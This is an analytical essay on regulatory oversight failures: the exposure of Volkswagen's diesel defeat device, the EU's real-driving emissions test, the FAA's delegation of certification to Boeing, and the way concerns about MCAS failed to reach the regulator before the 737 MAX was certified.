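On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted the defeat device to both regulators, while falsely implying that he had not known about it before. On 18 September the EPA issued a public notice of violation, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) said covered about 482,000 cars. CARB sent its own letter the same day and gave Volkswagen 45 business days to propose a recall, according to its *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Martin Winterkorn resigned as chief executive within a week.

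### Why the regulators' pressure worked

Because CARB could repeat the measurement whenever it liked, Volkswagen could not dismiss the results as an accident, as it could have with one strange reading. Repeating the measurement also let CARB test the company's excuses. If the cause had been a technical fault that the recall corrected, emissions on the road should have fallen to the expected level, but they did not.

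For a year, Volkswagen lost little by giving regulators poor explanations for the measurements, because it could keep selling cars while the discussion continued. Once regulators threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models, Volkswagen would lose sales for every further month it went without a convincing explanation.

CARB's power to withhold certificates achieved little without a measurement, as its handling of the larger 3.0-litre engines shows. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models with these engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi employees gave that assurance in a presentation on 24 March, but it was false, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had used its power to obtain a statement, which was more evidence under the manufacturer's control.

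After Volkswagen's admission, CARB told all carmakers that it would use enhanced testing procedures on modern diesels. CARB (2015) then told Volkswagen in a letter of 2 November that it had tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with a new screening method as well as the standard cycles. The EPA issued a second notice of violation that day, this time for the 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen at first denied installing any forbidden software in them. Seventeen days later, Audi admitted to three undisclosed auxiliary emission control devices and conceded that one of them was a defeat device.

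How much the outcome depended on the employee who ignored the script is less clear. CARB could have kept the 2016 models off the Californian market without knowing what caused the excess emissions. Without the employee, proving that Volkswagen had cheated would have taken longer, because road measurements alone could only raise suspicion. But those measurements led to the meeting where the employee told the truth instead of following the script.

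The $69,000 grant also understates the cost of exposing a defeat device, because it paid only for finding the discrepancy. CARB supplied its laboratory, and its engineers then spent more than a year on retests and meetings.

### Europe measured the gap earlier

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had tested diesel cars with portable equipment before the Americans did. In a 2011 report that Thompson and colleagues cite as a reason for their study, its researchers found that NOx exceeded the European limits on average by a factor of 4 to 7 over particular routes. They concluded that emissions on the road had not fallen as much as the limits had.

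Other road tests confirmed the problem. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips covering 6,400 km, and estimated that their NOx emissions on the road averaged about seven times the limit for the newest European cars. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the Commission's working group on real-driving emissions, so the people designing Europe's next test knew about the excess emissions a year before the scandal.

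EU law had prohibited defeat devices since 2007, but a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that before September 2015 no EU or national authority had looked for one or established that a carmaker was using one illegally.

Part of the explanation is that the Joint Research Centre could publish its findings but could not make a carmaker explain them or take a car off the market. Only the national authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. It had no strong reason to reconsider, because the car had passed the legally required test and the approval did not expire at the end of the model year. Until 2016, European carmakers also did not have to list their auxiliary emission strategies. A European official who wanted to know why a car's emissions were high on the road therefore had no such list to compare with the car's behaviour, and no approaching renewal deadline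 to use as leverage.

Volkswagen also stood out less in Europe. In California, two Volkswagens contrasted sharply with a much cleaner BMW, but in Europe high emissions were normal for diesels. The gap between test and road emissions therefore looked like a weakness of the official test that every carmaker exploited, and officials designed a better test. They were right that the test was weak, and ICCT (2015) likewise treats Volkswagen's illegal device as part of a broader problem with official testing. But officials could fix the test for future cars without asking whether a carmaker was already breaking the law.

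Legal power alone would not have been enough either. The German approval authority already had the power to act, but nobody had required it to investigate the high readings. It ordered a recall of Volkswagen's diesels only in October 2015, soon after the company's admission in the United States.

### How the EU's road test works

The Commission's working group considered two ways to make the official test harder to predict. A computer could generate a new random driving schedule for each laboratory test, or testers could measure cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The EU chose road testing. Its Real Driving Emissions test became binding for new models in September 2017, alongside an updated laboratory test.

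In the road test, the tester fits the portable equipment to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways. The rules do not fix the route or the speed at each moment, and traffic, hills and weather differ between trips. Engineers therefore cannot store a speed schedule in the car to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's engineers did. The driver also turns the steering wheel, so the software cannot identify the test by a wheel that stays still.

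The trip must still stay within set boundaries, or two testers could get very different results from the same car. Under the original rules, normal conditions meant temperatures from 0 to 30°C and altitudes up to 700 metres. An extended range covered −7 to 35°C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, but testers divided emissions measured in the extended conditions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. The car may climb no more than 1,200 metres per 100 km, and other rules exclude very aggressive and very gentle driving.

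The on-road result must not exceed the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. The NOx limit for a diesel car is 0.08 g/km, so a factor of 2.1 allows 0.168 g/km. The EU has lowered the factor twice.

| New models from | All new cars from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 0.168 |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 0.114 |
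| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 0.088 |

A small margin is reasonable because portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's. The first factor allowed a much larger margin, which gave carmakers time to redesign their cars. In the West Virginia team's comparison, the portable system and the laboratory differed by only 0.003 g/km. One comparison isn't enough to determine the right margin, but it hardly supports an extra 0.088 g/km.

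Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor of 2.1 in court, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only lawmakers could change. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

A car can pass when new but pollute too much later, or it can differ from the one the manufacturer submitted. Since 2019, the rules have therefore included road tests of customers' cars up to five years old or 100,000 km. Manufacturers must test some of these cars, and approval authorities must run their own checks each year. Accredited independent laboratories may also test cars and submit the results. The EU's 2018 approval law gave the Commission more powers, so outside testers can now get their results to an official who can act on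 them.

### How far the gap closed

The Joint Research Centre published an early check of the new test's effect in 2019. It drove 19 recent cars on the road, within and beyond the test's legal boundaries. The diesels approved under the first road limit, and those from the stage just before it, emitted less than 0.168 g/km of NOx in the regulated road test. The ICCT's estimate from five years earlier, seven times the limit, corresponds to about 0.56 g/km. The comparison is rough because the two groups of cars were small and different, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to the choice of cars.

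The same researchers found less reassuring results for other pollutants. Carbon monoxide emissions were up to 7.5 times higher in tests with harder acceleration. The rules required testers to record carbon monoxide during the official road test but set no on-road limit. Some petrol cars also emitted large numbers of particles when driven hard, and the particle limit did not apply to their type of engine.

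The boundaries would also have excluded the West Virginia team's most revealing route, the road to Mount Baldy. It climbs about 1,020 metres within a 59 km trip, or more than 1,700 metres per 100 km, and reaches slightly above 1,300 metres. The Jetta would have failed on the other routes anyway. But the BMW greatly exceeded the emissions limit only on the mountain, and a tester following the European rules could not have used that drive to fail it.

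Filter cleaning creates another gap. In the West Virginia tests, the number of particles from the two Volkswagens rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 when the soot filter burned itself clean. Under the European rules, if a car fails a road test during which the filter cleans itself, the manufacturer may have the result set aside once and repeat the test. It may also prepare the car by making sure that the filter has finished cleaning before the second test, though that result counts even if another cleaning begins.

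## Delegated certification: Boeing employees making the regulator's findings

The West Virginia team could check Volkswagen's evidence by renting cars and driving them, but outsiders cannot do the same with an airliner to find out what happens when a sensor fails soon after take-off. Someone has to judge the manufacturer's analyses instead, and the engineers best placed to do that usually work for the manufacturer.

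### What the FAA delegates

In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer must show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Boeing's engineers show compliance by submitting analyses and test results. The FAA can decide for itself whether these are good enough, or it can delegate the finding to another Boeing employee, who decides with the FAA's authority.

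A delegated finding counts as the FAA's decision, although people often call the process self-certification. The FAA can withdraw the authority to make such findings, and only the FAA can issue the type certificate. In a self-declaration, by contrast, the manufacturer states in its own name that a product meets the rules, and the regulator makes no finding before the product goes on sale. Delegation also differs from a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation examines the evidence, because the company whose design is under review pays and supervises the employee who makes the finding.

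### From individual engineers to a company unit

The FAA has delegated findings for more than 50 years, but it has changed whom it delegates to. Under the older system, it appointed individuals called designated engineering representatives, some of whom were independent consultants while others worked for manufacturers. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work.

The FAA set up the ODA programme in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises the company, and an experienced company then appoints its own authorised representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

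The new structure also placed Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to understand a documented FAA method of showing compliance. The panel concluded that this restriction prevented them from raising concerns freely.

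A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. But the House committee describes such removals as very rare, and they could be slow. In one case, the FAA became concerned about a representative's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001. The older system's main advantage may therefore have been regular contact with the FAA. Manufacturers also paid many of the older representatives, so the conflict of interest predated the ODA, but the ODA weakened the working relationship with the FAA that had helped to balance it.

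### From a certification plan to a finding

A large project such as the 737 MAX has dozens of certification plans. Each covers part of the design and sets out which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. A plan goes through roughly these stages:

1. Boeing proposes the plan.
2. The FAA decides whether to keep the plan or delegate it. In principle, the FAA keeps whatever is new or critical to safety and delegates what is well understood and low in risk.
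3. The FAA, or Boeing's ODA unit if the FAA has delegated this step too, accepts the plan as an adequate way to show compliance.
4. Boeing's engineers carry out the analyses and tests. The FAA must authorise the official flight tests before they begin.
5. An FAA engineer or an authorized representative decides whether the results show compliance.
6. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied.

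The FAA has to choose which findings to keep for itself before it knows the design well, so it relies on the manufacturer's description. After the crashes, the Secretary of Transportation appointed a panel of aviation and safety experts, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) noted that Boeing's early information played a key role in the FAA's choice. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports the Transportation Department inspector general's finding that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not list it as a significant change.

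When a regulator delegates the acceptance of certification plans, the company controls how compliance is shown as well as whether it has been shown. The international panel found that the FAA had initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX plans, and it did not think this was common elsewhere. In a February 2016 email, one of Boeing's own representatives complained that some Boeing groups described their route to certification in great detail and others gave no detail, so there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

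### How the balance shifted on the 737 MAX

The FAA kept most of the work at the start of the project but had delegated most of it by the end. The inspector general and the Special Committee give slightly different totals for how the work was divided early on.

| Count | Total items | Kept by the FAA | Delegated to Boeing | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Committee, initial division | 93 | 58 | 35 | 38% |
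| Inspector general, 2013 | 87 | 59 | 28 | 32% |
| Inspector general, November 2016 | 91 | 12 | 79 | 87% |

The FAA delegated to Boeing roughly 47 of the 59 plans it had first kept, by the inspector general's count. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, these eventually included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

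The Special Committee attributed the shift to the FAA's growing confidence in the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. According to *Delegated to Boeing*, an account posted on a pilots' forum, several FAA technical experts said that managers had pressed them to speed up certification when the MAX was nine months behind its Airbus rival. Both explanations could be true of different items. The FAA is meant to hand over a plan after its engineers have studied it and found little risk, so handing one over because they have no time to study it defeats the purpose of having kept it.

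Boeing's share of the certification work on the MAX had reached 87% four months before certification, according to the official count. Critics often claim that Boeing "self-certified" 96% of its own work, which is closer to a figure that the inspector general took from FAA data for 2018. That year, after the FAA had certified the MAX, four American manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

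These percentages don't measure how much of the important safety judgement a company made. A count of plans gives a routine cabin fitting the same weight as a flight control system. Delegating 87% of the plans could have been reasonable if the 12 the FAA kept had covered the most dangerous subjects. The transfer of the flight control plans is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the percentage.

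### About 65 representatives for each FAA engineer

An FAA office in Seattle oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives. In 2020 the inspector general counted 42 employees there, including 23 engineers who did both certification work and oversight, or one engineer for about 65 representatives. The international panel counted 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Gates cites a figure of 47 from the inspector general's 2021 audit.

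The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because FAA test pilots and training specialists in other offices also worked on the MAX. But the international panel found that the Seattle office had only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and that some of these staff had little airworthiness experience.

The FAA also did not direct this limited effort well. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive way to determine how many people ODA oversight needed. FAA inspectors and engineers often reported paperwork errors instead of problems that could affect critical systems. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still had no risk-based approach to overseeing ODAs. An earlier timeline of the MAX project shows that, while the FAA was certifying the aircraft, Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general's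 auditors were all finding problems that extended beyond the MAX and may have affected its certification (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020).

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move effort from early engineering reviews to later audits. They argued that a company with large financial incentives could not be relied on to make the right finding every time. Spot checks months or years later would probably miss an unsafe feature, they thought, and by then many aircraft might be carrying passengers. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, but the argument does not depend on that. If an unsafe feature is found in a later audit instead of an early review, the manufacturer may have to refit a whole fleet rather than change a design on paper.

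### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

Boeing sometimes treated the support of its authorized representatives, who were supposed to be acting for the FAA, as part of its case to the agency. In June 2012 an employee presented a plan for persuading the FAA to exempt the MAX from part of a newer rule on cockpit alerts. The plan required "buy-in" from these representatives. In a settlement that resolved several enforcement cases and took effect in 2016, the FAA barred the people in the top two posts in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company.

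Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part. Among the respondents:

- 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once.
- 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.
- 90% felt comfortable raising it with their management.
- 97% understood how to report it.

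Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised the 97% when members of Congress asked him about the survey, but knowing how to report pressure does not make it harmless. The 39% is less precise than it looks. The House committee sometimes writes that these employees "experienced" undue pressure and sometimes only that they perceived "potential" undue pressure. Only about a third of the representatives responded, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to do so. Even if nobody else felt any pressure, the 39% would still be about 200 people, or one in seven of Boeing's representatives.

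The respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. These problems can lead to the approval of an unsafe design even if no manager orders it, since a representative who has too little time to examine an analysis may approve it in good faith.

There is evidence besides the survey. The inspector general's 2021 audit cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a quick finding without leaving enough time for a review. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on its ODA unit. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected its response. In 2021 Boeing paid about $1.2 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of pressure or interference. By early 2024 an FAA expert panel had reviewed Boeing's safety culture and conducted more than 250 interviews. It still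 heard ODA members question whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

### Pressure inside the FAA

Some FAA employees thought their managers gave in to industry too easily. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit research organisation MITRE surveyed the 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety organisation and held interviews and focus groups. Of those who responded, 49% thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the service that certifies aircraft, 54% objected to how the agency delegated this work, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

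Other answers were more positive. Across the organisation, 71% of respondents believed their immediate manager supported safety, and 69% were comfortable reporting concerns. This suggests many respondents trusted the people they worked with more than the senior leaders who made the final decisions. Only 25% of staff responded, so the percentages may not represent the whole organisation. But the 43% of the 1,814 respondents who had doubts about delegation are still a lot of safety staff, about 780 people or 11% of everyone invited.

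The House committee describes three cases in which FAA managers overruled or did not support their own specialists.

Fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cable that controls the 737 MAX's rudder. When the FAA considered the previous generation of the 737 in 1997, it warned Boeing that new engines would require another look at this danger. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the managers' approach did not meet the minimum level of safety in the rules, and an oversight board supported the panel. The responsible manager nevertheless decided that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts.

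Boeing decided to leave out copper foil that helped protect the fuel tanks in the 787's wings from lightning. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later. An FAA official told the committee's staff that building the wings first allowed Boeing to argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk but may not deliver it without approval.

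According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed enclosing the Boeing 787's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries could comply without a container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

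Later events showed that the specialist was right only in the battery case. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and the committee chose these cases because they were troubling. Not all of the cases count against delegation, either. FAA managers made the final decisions on the rudder cable and the lightning protection themselves, so keeping all findings inside the agency would not have changed either outcome.

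A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced a test that the FAA itself ran. The simulator test examined pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure and took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### The case for delegation

Without delegation, the FAA would need far more people. Between 2013 and 2017, its certification service issued 4,173 approvals for modifications to existing designs (more than 800 a year), 10,340 approvals for parts, and 1,809 orders to correct unsafe conditions. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 testified that certifying the aircraft had taken 200,000 hours, which is about 100 people working full time for a year. Boeing's 1,500 representatives also have other duties, so the FAA would not need to replace them one for one, but an office of 42 people plainly could not do their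 certification work.

This is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it does not justify every existing arrangement. The FAA could leave routine findings to Boeing and still hire enough engineers to examine new flight control software. A staff shortage explains why the FAA delegates so much, but it does not show that the delegated work is safe to leave to the company.

The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best, because they have followed its design for years, while an FAA engineer may see only the finished analysis. But representatives under the earlier system also worked for manufacturers and had the same knowledge, and they had regular contact with the FAA. The agency can use Boeing engineers' expertise without letting Boeing choose the engineers or control what they tell the agency.

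Delegation can also erode the expertise that the FAA needs to supervise delegated work. If the agency delegates difficult work because its staff lack experience, they get fewer chances to gain that experience. The international panel suggested that the FAA engineers reviewing the MAX may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough.

The Special Committee judged the certification system effective but recommended improvements. Its members had decades of experience in aviation and safety, and they met FAA staff and a large group of Boeing engineers, test pilots and safety specialists. The committee described its approach as collaborative, not investigatory, and thought this encouraged people to speak freely. The drawback was that the committee did not set out to find fault. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including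 emails and the survey on undue pressure, so it could compare what officials told it with what employees had written at the time.

The House committee had its own bias, since its Democratic staff wrote the report. According to AJOT, a transport trade publication, two senior Republicans on the committee said the inspector general's 2020 timeline showed that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions it now had to reconsider. This does not contradict the main criticism of the ODA. In 2021 the inspector general agreed that the FAA had followed its process, but also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

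### What a low accident rate can show

Defenders of the system point to its safety record. According to the Special Committee, deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year. The FAA delegated findings throughout this period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

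The American figures leave out both 737 MAX crashes, however, because Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines are foreign carriers. Both crashes happened in the US government's 2019 fiscal year, the same 12 months for which the rate was 0.6.

It is also hard to tell how much delegation contributed to the improvement. The Special Committee itself credits better technology, training, procedures and oversight. Many of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before the FAA introduced the ODA programme, so their record reflects the older system. The House committee points out that the FAA had to ground two Boeing aircraft developed under the ODA, the 787 and the 737 MAX. Two designs are too few to compare reliably with earlier ones, and the committee accepts that the ODA did not cause all of their problems.

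A low accident rate for a whole country can also hide a dangerous new aircraft. Suppose a flawed model crashes on average once in every 250,000 flights, at least ten times the worldwide rate that the international panel gave. If it makes 100,000 flights in its first year, the expected number of crashes is 0.4. If crashes are independent, the probability of having none that year is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67%. In that case, the national statistics would not show that the certification had gone wrong.

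## How information about MCAS failed to reach the regulator

Boeing employees questioned the safety of MCAS several times before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. They asked what would happen if a sensor failed, if the software activated repeatedly, or if a pilot reacted slowly. Boeing did not pass these questions on to the FAA. Both 737 MAX crashes later involved a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation.

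### Why the MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more efficient rival to the 737, so Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The older 737's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 cm), so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

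The first problem appeared in a certification test called a wind-up turn, a tight turn at high speed and a high angle of attack. As pilots pulled back on the control column, they felt its resistance slacken, but the rules require the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software, MCAS. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This changed the forces pilots felt on the column.

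The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling requirements without MCAS. Its members noted nothing unsafe when they flew high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS switched off. So MCAS was at first mainly a way to meet a certification rule.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides with each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had built more safeguards into an earlier system of the same name on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That system used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column.

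### Ten seconds or four

In November 2012, an engineer discussed by email with two Boeing test pilots their simulator trials of a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn. One pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and called the condition "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The other pilot, with help from a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds. The engineer asked whether to rate the failure as "hazardous", assuming that pilots who knew the system would react in time, or as "catastrophic", because some would not.

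Boeing chose a rating of "hazardous", reasoning that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway stabiliser and would work as a team. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe, but the "hazardous" rating did not require Boeing to use a second sensor. Whether MCAS could rely on one sensor therefore depended on how fast pilots would react.

The four-second assumption allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these response times. The times came from guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming, and the three-second figure was decades old. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots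 took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

The panel also questioned Boeing's arithmetic. The probability of a hazardous failure had to be no more than 1 in 10 million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant range of conditions:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The system could therefore fail a thousand times more often than the target allowed and still be counted as meeting it. The panel said the factor of 10⁻³ was meant for selecting flight tests, not for this calculation. Such a factor makes sense only if the failure is dangerous only in those conditions, but a false sensor reading could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb, as it did on both accident flights.

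The one slow reaction in a simulator contradicted the assumption behind the safety rating, although it came more than three years before Boeing finalised MCAS and does not establish how airline pilots would behave. Boeing thought the result important enough to repeat in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these versions, but Boeing could find no record of giving any version to the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conceded that no specific rule required Boeing to share the result. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they had not known about the result either.

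### The plan to call MCAS an addition

On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees recorded in a company database their concern that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and its customers money because manuals and training had to change. They recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and describing the function as a revision of speed trim, an existing 737 system that also moves the stabiliser automatically.

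In an email on 7 June, an employee summarised the group's decision and wrote that "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. Boeing would therefore keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The group also agreed that a presentation to the European regulator would match this description. An authorized representative approved the plan.

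Boeing had a large financial stake in how much training pilots would need. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after computer-based lessons, without time in a simulator. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed the goal of 16 hours of training or less among the programme's open risks, and mentioned the addition of MCAS as one of the concerns. Under a 2011 contract described by the House committee, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if pilots needed simulator training.

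Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the existence of MCAS and that calling it part of speed trim was technically accurate, but it objected to the purpose of that description. The email is strong evidence of that purpose because the employee wrote down the reason at the time. However, no senior Boeing official attended the meeting.

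Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing officials mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the larger engines and other differences from the earlier model. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the inspector general concluded that the FAA did not emphasize MCAS because it had been described in terms of speed trim.

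### The 2016 redesign

Test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly when approaching a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 senior managers approved a wider role for MCAS.

| | Original design | Redesign of March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High speeds | Low speeds as well |
| Conditions for activation | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack, including at normal g-force |
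| Maximum stabiliser movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The original MCAS activated only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack and the high g-force of a hard manoeuvre. The redesigned software had to work near a stall at normal g-force, so it could no longer require the second condition. This made a single false angle-of-attack reading much more dangerous.

The higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a single activation would reach the old limit in just over two seconds, and the stabiliser would move equally far whether the pilot reacted in four seconds or 10. Reaching the new limit would take more than nine seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took 10 seconds would face all 2.5.

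In December 2015, an authorized representative asked colleagues, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures", but the design did not change. On 13 June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS counteracting his attempts to adjust the stabiliser, and the same representative recommended investigating. Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague thought the repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

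Engineers and pilots met on 22 June and decided that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign. Boeing later explained that the group had expected crews to manage the condition with well-understood techniques. In December 2018 the company told the FAA that its experts had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one, but their reasoning was in an email, not in the formal certification records. When Indonesian investigators later tried the scenario in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations without correction by the pilot.

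Information about MCAS was fragmented inside Boeing before it reached the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. The engineers working on the MAX reported to the heads of their own specialities rather than to Teal.

### Which FAA staff knew

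The inspector general found that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the more powerful MCAS, according to the aviation news service AIN (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training told the auditors they did not. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA personnel saw it in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because what an FAA test pilot knew did not automatically reach the engineer reviewing a safety analysis.

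The flight tests also gave an incomplete picture of MCAS. Some of the final tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version because Boeing was still updating the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

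The FAA had planned to retain approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. Boeing submitted one of them, on the stabiliser, in November 2016. The FAA accepted it in December and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a version of the other analysis, on the flight control computer, because it needed corrections. At the same time, it delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

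### Removing MCAS from the manuals

About three hours after managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official who worked on pilot training. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, writing that it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign when he sent the email. In January 2017, the pilot also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing differences between the MAX and its predecessor.

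Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company aimed to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. This is reasonable, since a manual that describes every function can bury the important ones. But the 2012 engineer had asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react in time. Boeing then removed that knowledge and still relied on pilots to react quickly. It expected them to treat unwanted MCAS activation as an ordinary runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure.

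Besides activating MCAS, a failed angle-of-attack sensor could make the control column shake to warn of a stall and produce false airspeed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when all of this happened at once.

### The warning that did not work

Boeing intended every MAX to have an "AOA Disagree" warning, which appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The warning could alert the crew to a probable sensor fault, but it could not stop MCAS. It worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional angle-of-attack display. These made up fewer than 20% of the MAXs delivered before the Lion Air crash.

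The defect began as an honest error. In July 2015 Boeing's software supplier, Rockwell Collins, fixed another problem with a change that made the warning appear only if the optional display was present. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this side effect.

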